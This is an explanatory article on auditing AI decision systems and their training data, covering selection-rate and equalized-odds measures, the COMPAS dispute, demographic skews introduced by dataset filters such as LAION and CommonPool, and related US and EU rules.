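# Auditing the datasets and live decisions of deployed AI systems: what the checks show and what they miss

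## What is audited, when, and by whom

An audit of an AI system is a structured check against stated criteria that produces evidence others can review. The audited systems make or shape decisions about individuals, such as how job applicants are ranked, who receives a welfare benefit, or which posts a social network takes down. Researchers have written about "algorithm auditing" since about 2014, at first mainly as a way to find discrimination. Accounting firms, start-ups and data-protection regulators have since developed their own audit methods.

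The word "audit" covers very different amounts of work. When an employer announces that its hiring tool has passed an audit, someone may have examined the data behind the tool, compared how many men and women it let through last year, or only confirmed that the company keeps logs.

### One job application

In an invented but ordinary case, a software company, the provider, has 200,000 old job applications, each labelled with whether a recruiter invited the applicant to an interview. It trains a model to predict that label from the rest of the application. An employer, the deployer, buys the finished tool and decides that applications scoring 0.65 or more will go forward. A woman applies to be a warehouse manager, the tool scores her application at 0.61, and she receives a rejection by email. The software logs the time, the application number, the model version, the score, the cut-off, the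 outcome and the name of any employee who changed it.

An auditor can inspect the data, the decisions or the log. A dataset audit examines where the 200,000 old applications came from, whom they leave out and what their labels mean. Here each label is a past recruiter's choice, so a model that predicts the labels well will also repeat the recruiters' habits. A bias audit compares outcomes between groups over, say, a year, without examining individual cases. The log provides traceability, which means that an auditor can link this woman's rejection to the data, model version, settings and people that produced it. Engineers can make the log tamper-evident, for instance with hash chains, so that later changes can be detected.

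The log entry holds one score and nothing about how men with similar applications fared. Comparing men and women requires a group label for every applicant, which the log in this example lacks. If the comparison shows a gap, the cause may be the old data, the employer's cut-off or who applied, and selection figures alone are not enough to distinguish these causes.

### Before release, at intervals, or continuously

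A provider can audit a tool before selling it, when the tool is still easier to change. Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki (2022), in *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence*, note that an early audit can influence a system's design more than an audit of a system already in use. But an audit before release cannot examine decisions about live applicants. In the example, it also could not have covered the 0.65 cut-off, because the employer chose that later.

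Most audits of deployed systems happen at intervals. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. Minkkinen and colleagues call periodic audits snapshots. Snapshots suit a model that stays the same between updates much better than an adaptive system, which may comply on the day of the audit but not a month later. Even a fixed model can give different results if a different mix of people starts to apply.

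Continuous auditing comes from accounting, where it dates from 1989. Minkkinen and colleagues applied it to AI and defined it as a nearly real-time electronic system that automatically audits an AI system for consistency with relevant norms and standards. They deliberately left "principles" out of the definition, because software can check a principle such as "treat applicants fairly" only after someone has turned it into a standard such as "keep the impact ratio at 0.8 or above over the last 30 days." They scored existing AI auditing tools and frameworks against six criteria for continuous auditing and found that few were directly suitable and many covered only one sector or problem.

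Computer scientists use the related term "runtime monitoring" for software that tracks a system's behaviour while it operates. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023) describes a monitor that reassesses fairness after every event. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a streaming monitor for decisions in areas such as lending, job applications and criminal justice.

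"Ethics-based auditing" has a different origin. Jakob Mökander and the philosopher Luciano Floridi developed it to govern automated decisions. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, 2023) defines it as a structured process for assessing whether an entity's past or present behaviour is consistent with predefined ethics principles. The entity can be an organisation or a piece of software. The definition does not require speed, so an annual review qualifies. It also takes the principles as given. An organisation may choose its own, and a good result then shows that its behaviour is consistent with those principles without establishing whether they are good ones. The literature is already large enough that *Ethics-based AI auditing* (Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki, 2024) systematically reviews how its contributors understand ethical principles.

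The phrase "real-time ethical auditing" sometimes appears in descriptions of AI governance. It borrows from all of these activities and has no settled definition. Brackmann's *Keeping AI in Check* uses a similar phrase, "continuous ethical auditing", for a process model that covers a system throughout its development, which is different from an alarm that goes off when live decisions start to drift. A buyer who sees such a phrase in a contract would do well to ask which activity it refers to.

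### Internal, commissioned and independent auditors

Internal auditors work for the provider or the deployer. Minkkinen and colleagues think continuous auditing suits them best because it needs constant access to the system, and internal auditors can see the data, the code and the logs. Their weakness is that the organisation they audit pays their salaries.

A commissioned auditor is an outside firm that the company hires. Mökander followed the pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent an ethics-based audit with one such auditor. Mökander discloses in the thesis that AstraZeneca also funded the doctoral research. It is hard to observe a company's internal activities closely without its cooperation, and that cooperation comes with ties like this funding.

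Independent auditors, such as regulators, academics and journalists, have no contract with the company they examine. Many have only black-box access, meaning they can send inputs to a system and see its outputs. Others work from public records. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* suggests that monitors could serve as trusted third-party watchdogs because they work without any knowledge of how the system was built. The mathematics does not require that knowledge, but a monitor still needs a complete and honest feed of decisions, which usually only the deployer can supply.

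Mökander warns that without a shared understanding of what an audit is, claims that a system has been audited are hard to verify and may do harm by giving a false sense of security.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The commonest bias audits start from a simple fraction:

selection rate = members of the group who receive the favourable decision ÷ all members of the group who applied

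impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. Men are the most selected group, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

The figure 0.8 matters because of the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for workplace discrimination, adopted the guidelines with three other federal bodies in 1978. Under the wording published by the EEOC (2024), federal agencies will generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and will generally not treat a rate above four-fifths that way. The wording doesn't cover a ratio of exactly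 four-fifths, as in the example. If the tool had selected one woman fewer, the ratio would be 0.78 and the tool would fail.

The guidelines qualify the rule in several ways that summaries often omit. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. In the example, a gap of 10 or more between two groups of 100 would arise by chance about 15 percent of the time, but a proportional gap between two groups of 10,000 would almost never do so.

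The agencies will usually not ask an employer to evaluate the separate parts of its hiring process if the whole process shows no adverse impact, a provision the EEOC text calls the "bottom line". An AI tool that screens out too many women could therefore escape attention if recruiters made up the difference at the interview stage. If an employer keeps no figures and employs fewer members of a group than the labour market would suggest, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing records.

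In May 2023 the EEOC issued *Title VII and AI* (2023), a technical document on how existing law on adverse impact may apply to AI hiring tools. (Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that prohibits employment discrimination.) The federal government has since turned against this approach. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional. Its main argument is that holding employers liable for unequal results, whatever their likely intent, pushes them to make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. It cites the city of New Haven, which had to choose between keeping the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better and throwing them out because of that disparity. Under the opinion, a person who sues must show that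 the specific practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative would cause less of it. The employer need only show that the practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The Justice Department said employers could use aptitude tests and SAT scores without fear that differences between groups' scores would by themselves put them in violation of the law.

The guidelines were still in effect when the opinion appeared, but the commission is in the process of withdrawing them. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The National Law Review reported that the commission's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but the commission had not issued a final rule when that report appeared. The commission says the withdrawal would not affect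 how other agencies apply the guidelines. Auditors can still calculate the impact ratio whether or not the guidelines are withdrawn, because it is only arithmetic.

### Demographic parity and equalized odds

An impact ratio of exactly 1 for every group amounts to demographic parity, the requirement that the chance of a favourable decision be the same in each group:

P(advance | woman) = P(advance | man)

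In the example the two sides are 0.4 and 0.5, so the tool passes the four-fifths rule, if barely, and fails demographic parity.

Neither measure takes account of whether the decisions were correct. Equalized odds does. It needs two rates for each group:

true positive rate = qualified members who advance ÷ all qualified members

false positive rate = unqualified members who advance ÷ all unqualified members

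A tool satisfies equalized odds when its true positive and false positive rates are equal, or nearly equal, across groups. Researchers often use a weaker version, equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) presents a specification language that can express both equal opportunity and demographic parity.

Suppose the auditor somehow knew which of the 200 applicants could do the job. The same totals, 50 men and 40 women advancing, could then hide quite different situations:

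| | Qualified (of 100) | Qualified who advance | Unqualified who advance | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, men | 50 | 45 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Case A, women | 50 | 35 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Case B, men | 60 | 45 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| Case B, women | 44 | 33 | 7 | 0.75 | 0.125 |

The impact ratio is 0.8 in both cases. In case A the tool rejects 15 qualified women and only 5 qualified men, which clearly violates equalized odds. In case B it satisfies equalized odds exactly, and the gap in selection comes entirely from the different numbers of qualified applicants. But because those numbers differ, equal error rates make the tool's recommendation less reliable for women. Of the women it advanced in case B, 82.5 percent were qualified (33 of 40), compared with 90 percent of the men (45 of 50).

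### The COMPAS dispute

That tension became a public dispute in 2016 over COMPAS, a tool some US courts consult to estimate how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and checked them against whether the defendants reoffended over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated about 45 percent of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with about 23 percent of white defendants. Among those who did, it had rated 48 percent of white defendants as low risk, compared with 28 percent of Black defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

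Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that this was the wrong test. Among the defendants in ProPublica's own data whom the tool had rated medium or high risk, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants went on to reoffend. The rating therefore meant about the same thing for both groups. This property is a form of calibration. A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score reoffend at the same rate, regardless of group.

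Both sides calculated correctly, but their measures gave different results because the groups had different base rates of reoffending. About 51 percent of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with about 39 percent of the white defendants.

A short derivation shows why. Call the base rate *p*, the true positive rate TPR, and the share of flagged people who do reoffend PPV, for positive predictive value. In a group of *N* people the tool correctly flags *p* × *N* × TPR reoffenders. Dividing by PPV gives the total number of people flagged, and a share 1 − PPV of them are false alarms. Divide the false alarms by the (1 − *p*) × *N* people who do not reoffend, and the false positive rate is

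FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Suppose a tool has a PPV and a TPR of 0.6 in two groups of 100 people, one with 50 reoffenders and the other with 20. In the group with more reoffenders, it flags 50 people, including 20 of the 50 who would not have reoffended, so its false positive rate is 40 percent. In the other group, it flags 20 people, including 8 of the 80 who would not have reoffended, so the rate is 10 percent. Adjusting the model cannot remove this difference while PPV and TPR stay equal across the groups, unless the tool raises no false alarms or catches no reoffenders.

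The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in 2017. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for scores on a scale. Unless the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect, a calibrated score cannot also have equal error rates. Equal error rates here mean that the average score among reoffenders is the same in every group, as is the average among everyone else. The COMPAS data remain a standard test case, and Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues used them to test their monitor in *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025).

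The theorem does not settle which measure should give way. A judge who reads a score has reason to want calibration, because otherwise a 7 would mean different things for different defendants. A defendant who would never have reoffended cares more about the chance of being wrongly labelled high risk. Defenders of calibration argue that false positive rates can differ between groups even when the tool treats people of equal risk alike. Critics reply that the base rates come from arrests, which depend partly on where the police choose to look. An organisation could equalise the error rates by setting a different cut-off for each group, but people with the same score would then get different results because of their race. Title VII has barred employers from doing this with employment tests since 1991.

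Whoever sets the criteria for an audit has to pick a measure, and the audit report should explain the choice. In hiring, missing data often narrow the options. An employer never finds out how the people it rejected would have done in the job, so nobody can calculate a true positive rate. Selection rates can be calculated from just the list of who applied and who advanced.

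## Checking what a dataset contains and whom it leaves out

A dataset audit can find problems that a list of decisions would not reveal, such as a group that hardly appears in the data. *SoUnD Framework* (Díaz, Dev and colleagues, 2024) organises such audits around who is in the data, what content it holds and how the two are associated. An auditor also has to find out where the data came from, whether the labels are right and what the makers discarded.

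The arithmetic in this section uses invented figures for the 200,000 old job applications in the earlier example. Most published audits examine much larger collections of text and images from the web, because outsiders can download them, while companies rarely publish hiring records.

### Source and licence

The auditor first establishes who collected the records, when, for what purpose and under what terms. For the job applications, the auditor finds out which employers supplied them and whether anyone told the applicants that their applications might train software. A simple measure is the share of records whose source and licence the provider can document. Díaz and colleagues cite an earlier audit that traced the licensing and use of more than 1,800 datasets. *Queer inclusion in speech datasets* (2026), an audit of collections of voice recordings, adds questions about how the makers recruited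 speakers and whether speakers described their own gender or had to pick from a fixed list.

Sources can also disappear. LAION, a German non-profit, publishes datasets of captioned images that developers use to train image generators. The datasets contain the images' web addresses, not the images themselves. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used a September 2022 copy of one dataset, which still held 90.7 percent of the original pairs. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, tried about a million addresses from a larger dataset and retrieved 46 percent of the images. LAION had withdrawn that dataset in 2023 and released a cleaned version in 2024. Anyone auditing such a dataset today is therefore examining different data from what developers used a few years ago.

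### Counting people and groups

The basic measure compares a group's share of the data with its share of some reference population:

representation ratio = group's share of the dataset ÷ group's share of the reference population

Suppose women wrote 60,000 of the 200,000 applications, or 30 percent, but make up 45 percent of the people in the region who are qualified for the job. The ratio of the two shares is 0.30 ÷ 0.45, or about 0.67. To score all groups at once, an auditor can add up the gaps between each group's two shares and halve the total to get the total variation distance. Here it is ½ × (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15, so 15 percent of the records would have to be replaced with applications from women for the dataset to match the qualified population. *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) bases a standardised score on this distance, designed for surveys but also proposed for training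 data.

The result depends heavily on the reference population. If only 20 percent of current warehouse managers are women, the same 60,000 applications over-represent women relative to people already in the job. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found that white people made up 50 to 60 percent of the faces in their sample. They compared this with a "balanced" share of 16 percent, roughly one sixth, because they used six racial categories. That baseline does not depend on how many people belong to each category, and they acknowledge that equal shares are not always the fairest mix.

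Missing group labels cause more trouble in hiring data. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of the public employment agency Barcelona Activa, covers about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies. Of these, 24 percent had no recorded gender and 14.5 percent no country of origin. If half of the pairings with a recorded gender involved women, the share for all pairings could be anywhere from 38 to 62 percent. The data also lacked candidates' qualifications, skills and work experience, so the auditors could not compare similarly qualified people.

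*The Gold in Bias* (2026) recommends checking whether missing values cluster in particular groups and looking for proxies, which are fields that indicate a person's group even when the group label is absent. For example, a US zip code often indicates race.

### Checking the labels

To check labels, an auditor draws a sample and has someone examine it again:

label error rate = wrong labels ÷ labels checked

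Suppose the auditor checks the labels on 1,000 of the applications, 700 from men and 300 from women, against the recruiters' old emails and finds that 50 are wrong, an error rate of 5 percent. If 14 of the errors are in men's applications and 36 are in women's, the rate is 2 percent for men and 12 percent for women, so the model has learned from much less accurate labels for women than the overall rate suggests.

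The person doing the checking makes mistakes too. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of image benchmarks, measured these mistakes with control images whose right answers the researchers knew. Its annotator never called a correct label wrong but missed 29 percent of the wrong ones. The study corrects for this as follows:

true error rate = (observed rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (1 − false alarm rate − miss rate)

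With the same annotator, the 5 percent in the hiring example would become 0.05 ÷ 0.71, or about 7 percent.

The study's own error rates are far higher, with one estimate of 47 percent for part of a benchmark called ImageNet-Hard. These rates are not typical of ordinary datasets, because the makers of benchmarks like ImageNet-Hard deliberately keep the images that models get wrong, and a model often seems wrong because the image is mislabeled.

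Annotators can also overlook things, especially in object detection, where they must mark every object in a picture. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) compares the original annotations of several datasets with new, validated ones. It also tests "soft" labels, which express uncertainty instead of giving a single answer.

None of these checks would catch the main weakness of the hiring labels, which record recruiters' choices and not who could do the job.

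### Associations and hateful text

A dataset can contain enough women and still describe them differently from men. To measure this, an auditor picks a word and compares the people it appears with to the dataset as a whole:

relative change = group's share of records containing the word ÷ group's share of all records − 1

If women wrote 30 percent of all applications but only 15 percent of those containing the word "captain", the relative change is 0.15 ÷ 0.30 − 1, or −50 percent. The logarithm of 0.15 ÷ 0.30 is called pointwise mutual information. A model that learned to score applications higher for containing "captain" would favour men even if it had no data on applicants' sex.

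For harmful content, auditors usually run a classifier over a sample and count the texts that score above a threshold. In 2023 Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, in *Into the LAION's Den*, used this method to compare the captions in LAION-400M, which has 400 million pairs, with those in LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B. Their measure was

hate content rate = 100 × texts scoring above the threshold ÷ texts sampled

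Researchers sampled 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the larger LAION-2B. The open-source classifier pysentimiento scored each caption from 0 to 1 for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech. At a threshold of 0.5, the rate was 0.298 percent in LAION-400M and 0.344 percent in LAION-2B.

That is an increase of about 15 percent. Birhane and colleagues report a deliberately cautious 12 percent by comparing the top of the smaller dataset's confidence interval with the bottom of the larger one's. Either way, the rate is about 3 captions in 1,000, but that comes to roughly 8 million captions in LAION-2B.

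The comparison does not show that size was the cause, because LAION had also lowered the minimum similarity score between a caption and its image from 0.3 to 0.28. Birhane and colleagues mention this as a possible explanation. The result also depends on a single classifier, which gave a hatefulness score of 0.902 to a headline claiming that President Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants. Some readers would call that headline partisan politics rather than hate speech.

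LAION supplies its own safety scores, but they are based only on the images. Of the image-caption pairs scored as safe, about 0.24 percent had captions that pysentimiento rated as probably hateful. Some of the worst captions accompanied inoffensive pictures.

### What a filter removes

Before training, developers usually discard part of what they have collected. To see whom this affects, an auditor compares the data before and after:

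exclusion rate = group's records removed ÷ group's records before filtering

Suppose the provider of the hiring tool discards every application with a gap of more than a year in the employment history, on the theory that such records are incomplete. More women than men have taken time off to raise children, so the rule affects them more:

| | Before | Removed | Exclusion rate | After | Share before | Share after |
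|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 140,000 | 28,000 | 20% | 112,000 | 70% | 75.7% |
| Women | 60,000 | 24,000 | 40% | 36,000 | 30% | 24.3% |

The pass rate is the share of each group that remains after filtering, here 0.8 for men and 0.6 for women. Even if the filter doesn't use sex as a criterion, the number of men per woman is multiplied by the ratio of the pass rates, rising from 2.33 to 2.33 × 0.8 ÷ 0.6 = 3.11.

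The calculation needs the 52,000 discarded applications, or at least a count of them by group. Dataset makers often keep neither the discarded records nor the counts. *SoK* (2026), a review of datasets of encrypted internet traffic, points out that public datasets mostly contain the final samples and labels, and may not include any history of what their makers removed. Other researchers can train models on such data and reproduce the published scores, but they may be unable to find out what is missing.

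### The CLIP filter in CommonPool

The makers of C4, a large collection of English web text, used a list of banned words to remove pages. In an early audit of such filtering, Jesse Dodge and colleagues found in 2021 that the list was more likely to remove text that mentions marginalised groups, including gay and lesbian people.

In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) applied the identity words from that audit to CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs from the web. CommonPool was released for DataComp, a competition in selecting training data. A standard way to filter it uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns images and text into lists of numbers so that software can calculate how well a caption matches a picture. The filter keeps the best-matching 30 percent of pairs.

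Hong and colleagues ran this filter on a version of CommonPool with 12.8 million pairs and compared pass rates across groups. The filter kept 3.84 million pairs. CommonPool has no group labels, so the researchers inferred groups from faces, web addresses and words in the captions.

Captions containing words such as "lesbian", "transgender" and "bisexual" passed the CLIP filter much less often than captions with other identity words. This resembles the C4 result, although nobody had trained CLIP to detect offensive text.

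Pass rates varied widely by language. English captions made up 35.5 percent of a random sample but would account for about 57 percent of the filtered data, because they passed 48 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent overall. Spanish, Dutch, French and other Western European languages had the next highest pass rates. Images from websites with non-Western country domains, or on servers in non-Western countries, generally passed less often. The gap between countries was smaller among English captions alone, so language explains part of it.

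For faces, Hong and colleagues ran Amazon's Rekognition software on 100,000 images and analysed the roughly 11,000 in which it found exactly one face. Images labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42.1 percent before filtering and by 63.9 percent after. They call this "exclusion amplification", meaning that the filter widens the gap by removing a larger share of data from a group that is already under-represented than from other groups. The male pass rate was only 3.8 percentage points higher than the female rate, but because the filter discards most images of either sex, that difference made male images about 15 percent more likely to pass.

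They checked this with a second method, which compared each face with reference photographs of people who had stated their own gender and race. It labelled 3,070 images male and 2,444 female. Of these, 847 male and 608 female images passed, so the male surplus grew from 26 to 39 percent. Both methods found more male than female images, but the size of the surplus differed considerably between them.

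Exclusion amplification did not appear everywhere. Images labelled white were the largest racial group, at 66.8 percent, but they passed less often than images labelled Black or Latino. Images labelled Asian passed least often. Girls and very young women were more numerous than boys and young men and more likely to pass, but above the age of 20, men were more numerous and more likely to pass. Captions containing "woman" or "women" passed 61 percent of the time, twice the overall rate, even though pictures of women passed less often than pictures of men. An auditor who checks captions can therefore reach a different conclusion about whether a filter excludes women than one who checks the pictures.

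The audit also does not establish that CLIP scores otherwise identical image-text pairs differently because of the group. The differences in exclusion rates could also arise if some groups appear more often on websites with careful captions. The cause matters less to someone who wants to know what is in the filtered data, since the images are missing either way.

The filter also had consequences for licensing, because selecting for well-captioned images tends to favor images that somebody was paid to caption. Stock photo sites, which sell images, had the highest pass rates of any type of website. Teachers Pay Teachers, a marketplace where teachers sell worksheets to other teachers, also had one of the highest pass rates.

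### Filters for text since then

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues audited four filters that developers use to clean text for language models in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026). One filter, a list of sexual words that C4's makers had also used, flagged 76.8 percent of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5 percent of those mentioning cisgender people. It also flagged 61.4 percent of sentences mentioning women, compared with 47.3 percent for men. Another filter, a list of mainly racist and misogynist slurs, flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones, at 3.5 percent and 5.7 percent.

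Stranisci and colleagues calculated these percentages only among sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so the list would not necessarily remove three quarters of all text about transgender people. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of those that the filters flagged. But the researchers had deliberately chosen many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so this figure is not a general error rate for the filters.

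Filters meant to select good writing may affect whom a dataset leaves out more than filters for offensive words do. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier work showing that quality filters trained on Wikipedia and similar text favour writing from wealthy, educated, urban areas. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a study of queer slang, found that how well a language model handled a slang term was significantly related to the term's quality score but not to its toxicity score. It tentatively suggests that quality filters explain why such slang is scarce in training data.

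### The people in LAION-400M

Earlier researchers had linked larger training sets to more racial misclassification, but they had no labels for most of the people in the data. Girrbach and colleagues set out to label everyone in LAION-400M. A detection program drew 276,824,258 boxes around people. They discarded boxes less than 30 pixels wide or high, because gender was too hard to recognise reliably at that size, and kept about 200 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

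For gender, three AI models that can interpret images each labelled 3 million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. The researchers picked 100,000 boxes, nearly all of which had the same label from all three models, and trained a smaller classifier on most of them. This classifier then labelled the whole dataset. It was 97.2 percent accurate on the boxes set aside for testing, and 95 and 90 percent accurate on two other datasets labelled by people.

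For race and ethnicity, the researchers first searched the captions for countries and terms associated with seven categories. The same three models labelled a million images per category, and the researchers again kept only the images that all three labelled the same way. The resulting classifier was 87.4 percent accurate on its test images. Both test sets consist mostly of images that the three models had labelled the same way, and these are probably easier to classify than the rest. A high score also means that the classifier's labels match those of other models, not how the people in the pictures would describe themselves.

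About 42 percent of the boxes showed men and 35 percent showed women. Race was unclear in more than half. White people appeared in about 28 percent, roughly four times as many as Black people, the next largest group.

The researchers then looked at captions containing any of 63 words related to crime. Men appeared with these words 57 percent more often than their share of the dataset would suggest, Black people 51 percent more often and people labelled Middle Eastern 206 percent more often. White and East Asian people each appeared 22 percent less often. The list includes words such as "assault", "arrest" and "prosecution", so a caption could describe a victim, a police officer or a lawyer, and the figures don't measure how often captions call members of a group criminals.

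The most original part of the work tests whether models trained on such data repeat its skews. For each of about 2,600 words for people, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", the researchers took the images captioned with it that showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women. They then measured how strongly CLIP models trained on LAION-400M associated the same word with pictures of women or men. Finally, they had two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion draw 100 pictures for each word and counted the women.

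The skew in the data predicted the skew in the models well. For one CLIP model, it explained 57, 64 or 71 percent of the variation between words, depending on which pictures the researchers used as probes. For Stable Diffusion, it explained about 64 percent. The paper summarises this by saying that the data explain 60 to 70 percent of gender bias.

This percentage is the R² of a straight-line fit. It measures how well one can predict which words lean male or female, not how far they lean, so a model that doubled every skew in its data would still have an R² of 100 percent. The researchers also did not retrain a model on rebalanced data, which would be a more direct test of cause. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who were not white.

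### When the group label is a guess

These audits rely on software to guess people's race and gender, so the software's errors become part of the result. The clearest evidence comes from Dominguez-Catena and colleagues, who ran two widely used programs, FairFace and DeepFace, on the same 79,902 faces from LAION-5B. FairFace classified 57 to 61 percent of the faces as men, while DeepFace classified more than 70 percent as men. The margin of error from sampling was about half a percentage point, far smaller than the gap between the programs. Black women were under-represented according to DeepFace's labels but slightly over-represented according to FairFace's.

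Error rates also differ by race. On its own benchmark, FairFace correctly identifies the race of 93.7 percent of white people and 75.4 percent of everyone else.

This problem is worst for small groups. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 pictures show members of some group. A classifier correctly labels 75 percent of them (1,500) and wrongly assigns 2 percent of the other 98,000 pictures (1,960) to the group. It therefore labels 3,460 pictures as showing members, about 1.7 times the true number, and more than half of those labels are wrong. An auditor who knows both error rates can recover the right total with the same kind of correction as for label errors. But error rates measured on a benchmark of clear portraits may not hold for blurry pictures from the web, and the correction does not identify which of the 3,460 labels are wrong.

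Girrbach and colleagues reply that nobody could label 200 million people by hand, and that their labels describe how people appear, not who they are. This is a reasonable defence for studying what a model could learn from appearances, since the model also gets only the picture, but a weaker one for counting how many Black women a dataset contains. They left out non-binary people, saying that pictures rarely show whether someone is non-binary, and acknowledge that this adds to their absence from AI datasets. They recommend that future collections let people identify themselves.

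Another option is to guess less often. *MONET* (2026) introduces an image dataset and uses an AI model to audit about 5 million of its images. The model was told to name visible evidence before choosing a label and to answer "unknown" when the evidence was insufficient. The audit found mostly European and North American settings, and the results were published with the dataset. Allowing "unknown" avoids some wrong labels, but if one group's pictures get that answer more often than another's, the counts will still be skewed.

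### Datasheets and the current rules

For a long time, dataset makers decided for themselves what to disclose. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet, a document in which the makers answer standard questions about why they created a dataset, what it contains and how they collected it. Datasheets were voluntary. *The Global Representativeness Index* points out that they also describe the people in a dataset in words rather than with a score.

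The European Union's AI Act now makes parts of this compulsory for high-risk systems, which include hiring tools. The current text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires providers to have suitable data management practices that cover the data's origin, labelling and cleaning, its gaps and possible biases, and the assumptions about what it is supposed to measure. The last requirement would oblige the provider in the example to consider whether "invited to interview" measures ability.

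The data must also be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The article sets no numerical limits. It mentions cleaning but does not require reporting of exclusion rates by group.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The duties for the category that includes hiring now start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* from AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. The amended Act also allows providers of high-risk systems to exceptionally process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 4a*). A provider could therefore use what people have said about themselves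 instead of labels guessed by a classifier.

Providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have separate duties under the Act. Díaz and colleagues note that these providers must document where their data came from, its main characteristics and how they looked for biases.

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Generative artificial intelligence*, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites (California Legislature, 2024). Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025) counts 12 required disclosures, including the sources and owners of the data and the number of data points. But the law does not define "high-level" and, according to Conventus Law, provides no compliance mechanism.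 It covers AI that generates content such as text and images, so a hiring tool that only produces scores falls outside it.

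## Why a dataset audit does not settle whether the system is fair

A provider can document every source, correct every label and fill every gap in its data, and still sell a tool that treats people unfairly. The labels in the hiring example may accurately record whom recruiters invited, but the employer wants to know who can do the job. A well-known algorithm in US health care had the same kind of fault, and researchers had enough data to measure it.

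### When the target stands in for something else

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. These programmes are expensive, so software helps choose who gets in. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, using records from 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The algorithm turned a year of insurance claims into a risk score. Patients in the top 3 percent qualified automatically. Doctors received information about others in the top 45 percent and considered whether to enrol them.

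The algorithm did not use race, yet at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

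The fault lay in what the algorithm's makers chose to predict. They used the expected cost of a patient's care as a measure of need. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than care for white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for this gap, including poverty, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. An algorithm that predicts cost accurately will therefore tend to rank a Black patient below an equally ill white one.

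An auditor who checked the costs against the original bills might have found no errors. Adding more Black patients to the data would have improved the predictions of their costs without making cost a better measure of their illness. A test of the algorithm's output would also have looked reassuring if it used cost as the target. In the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and white patients $34,059, so the score was roughly calibrated for cost. The problem appeared only when the researchers compared scores with diagnoses and laboratory results.

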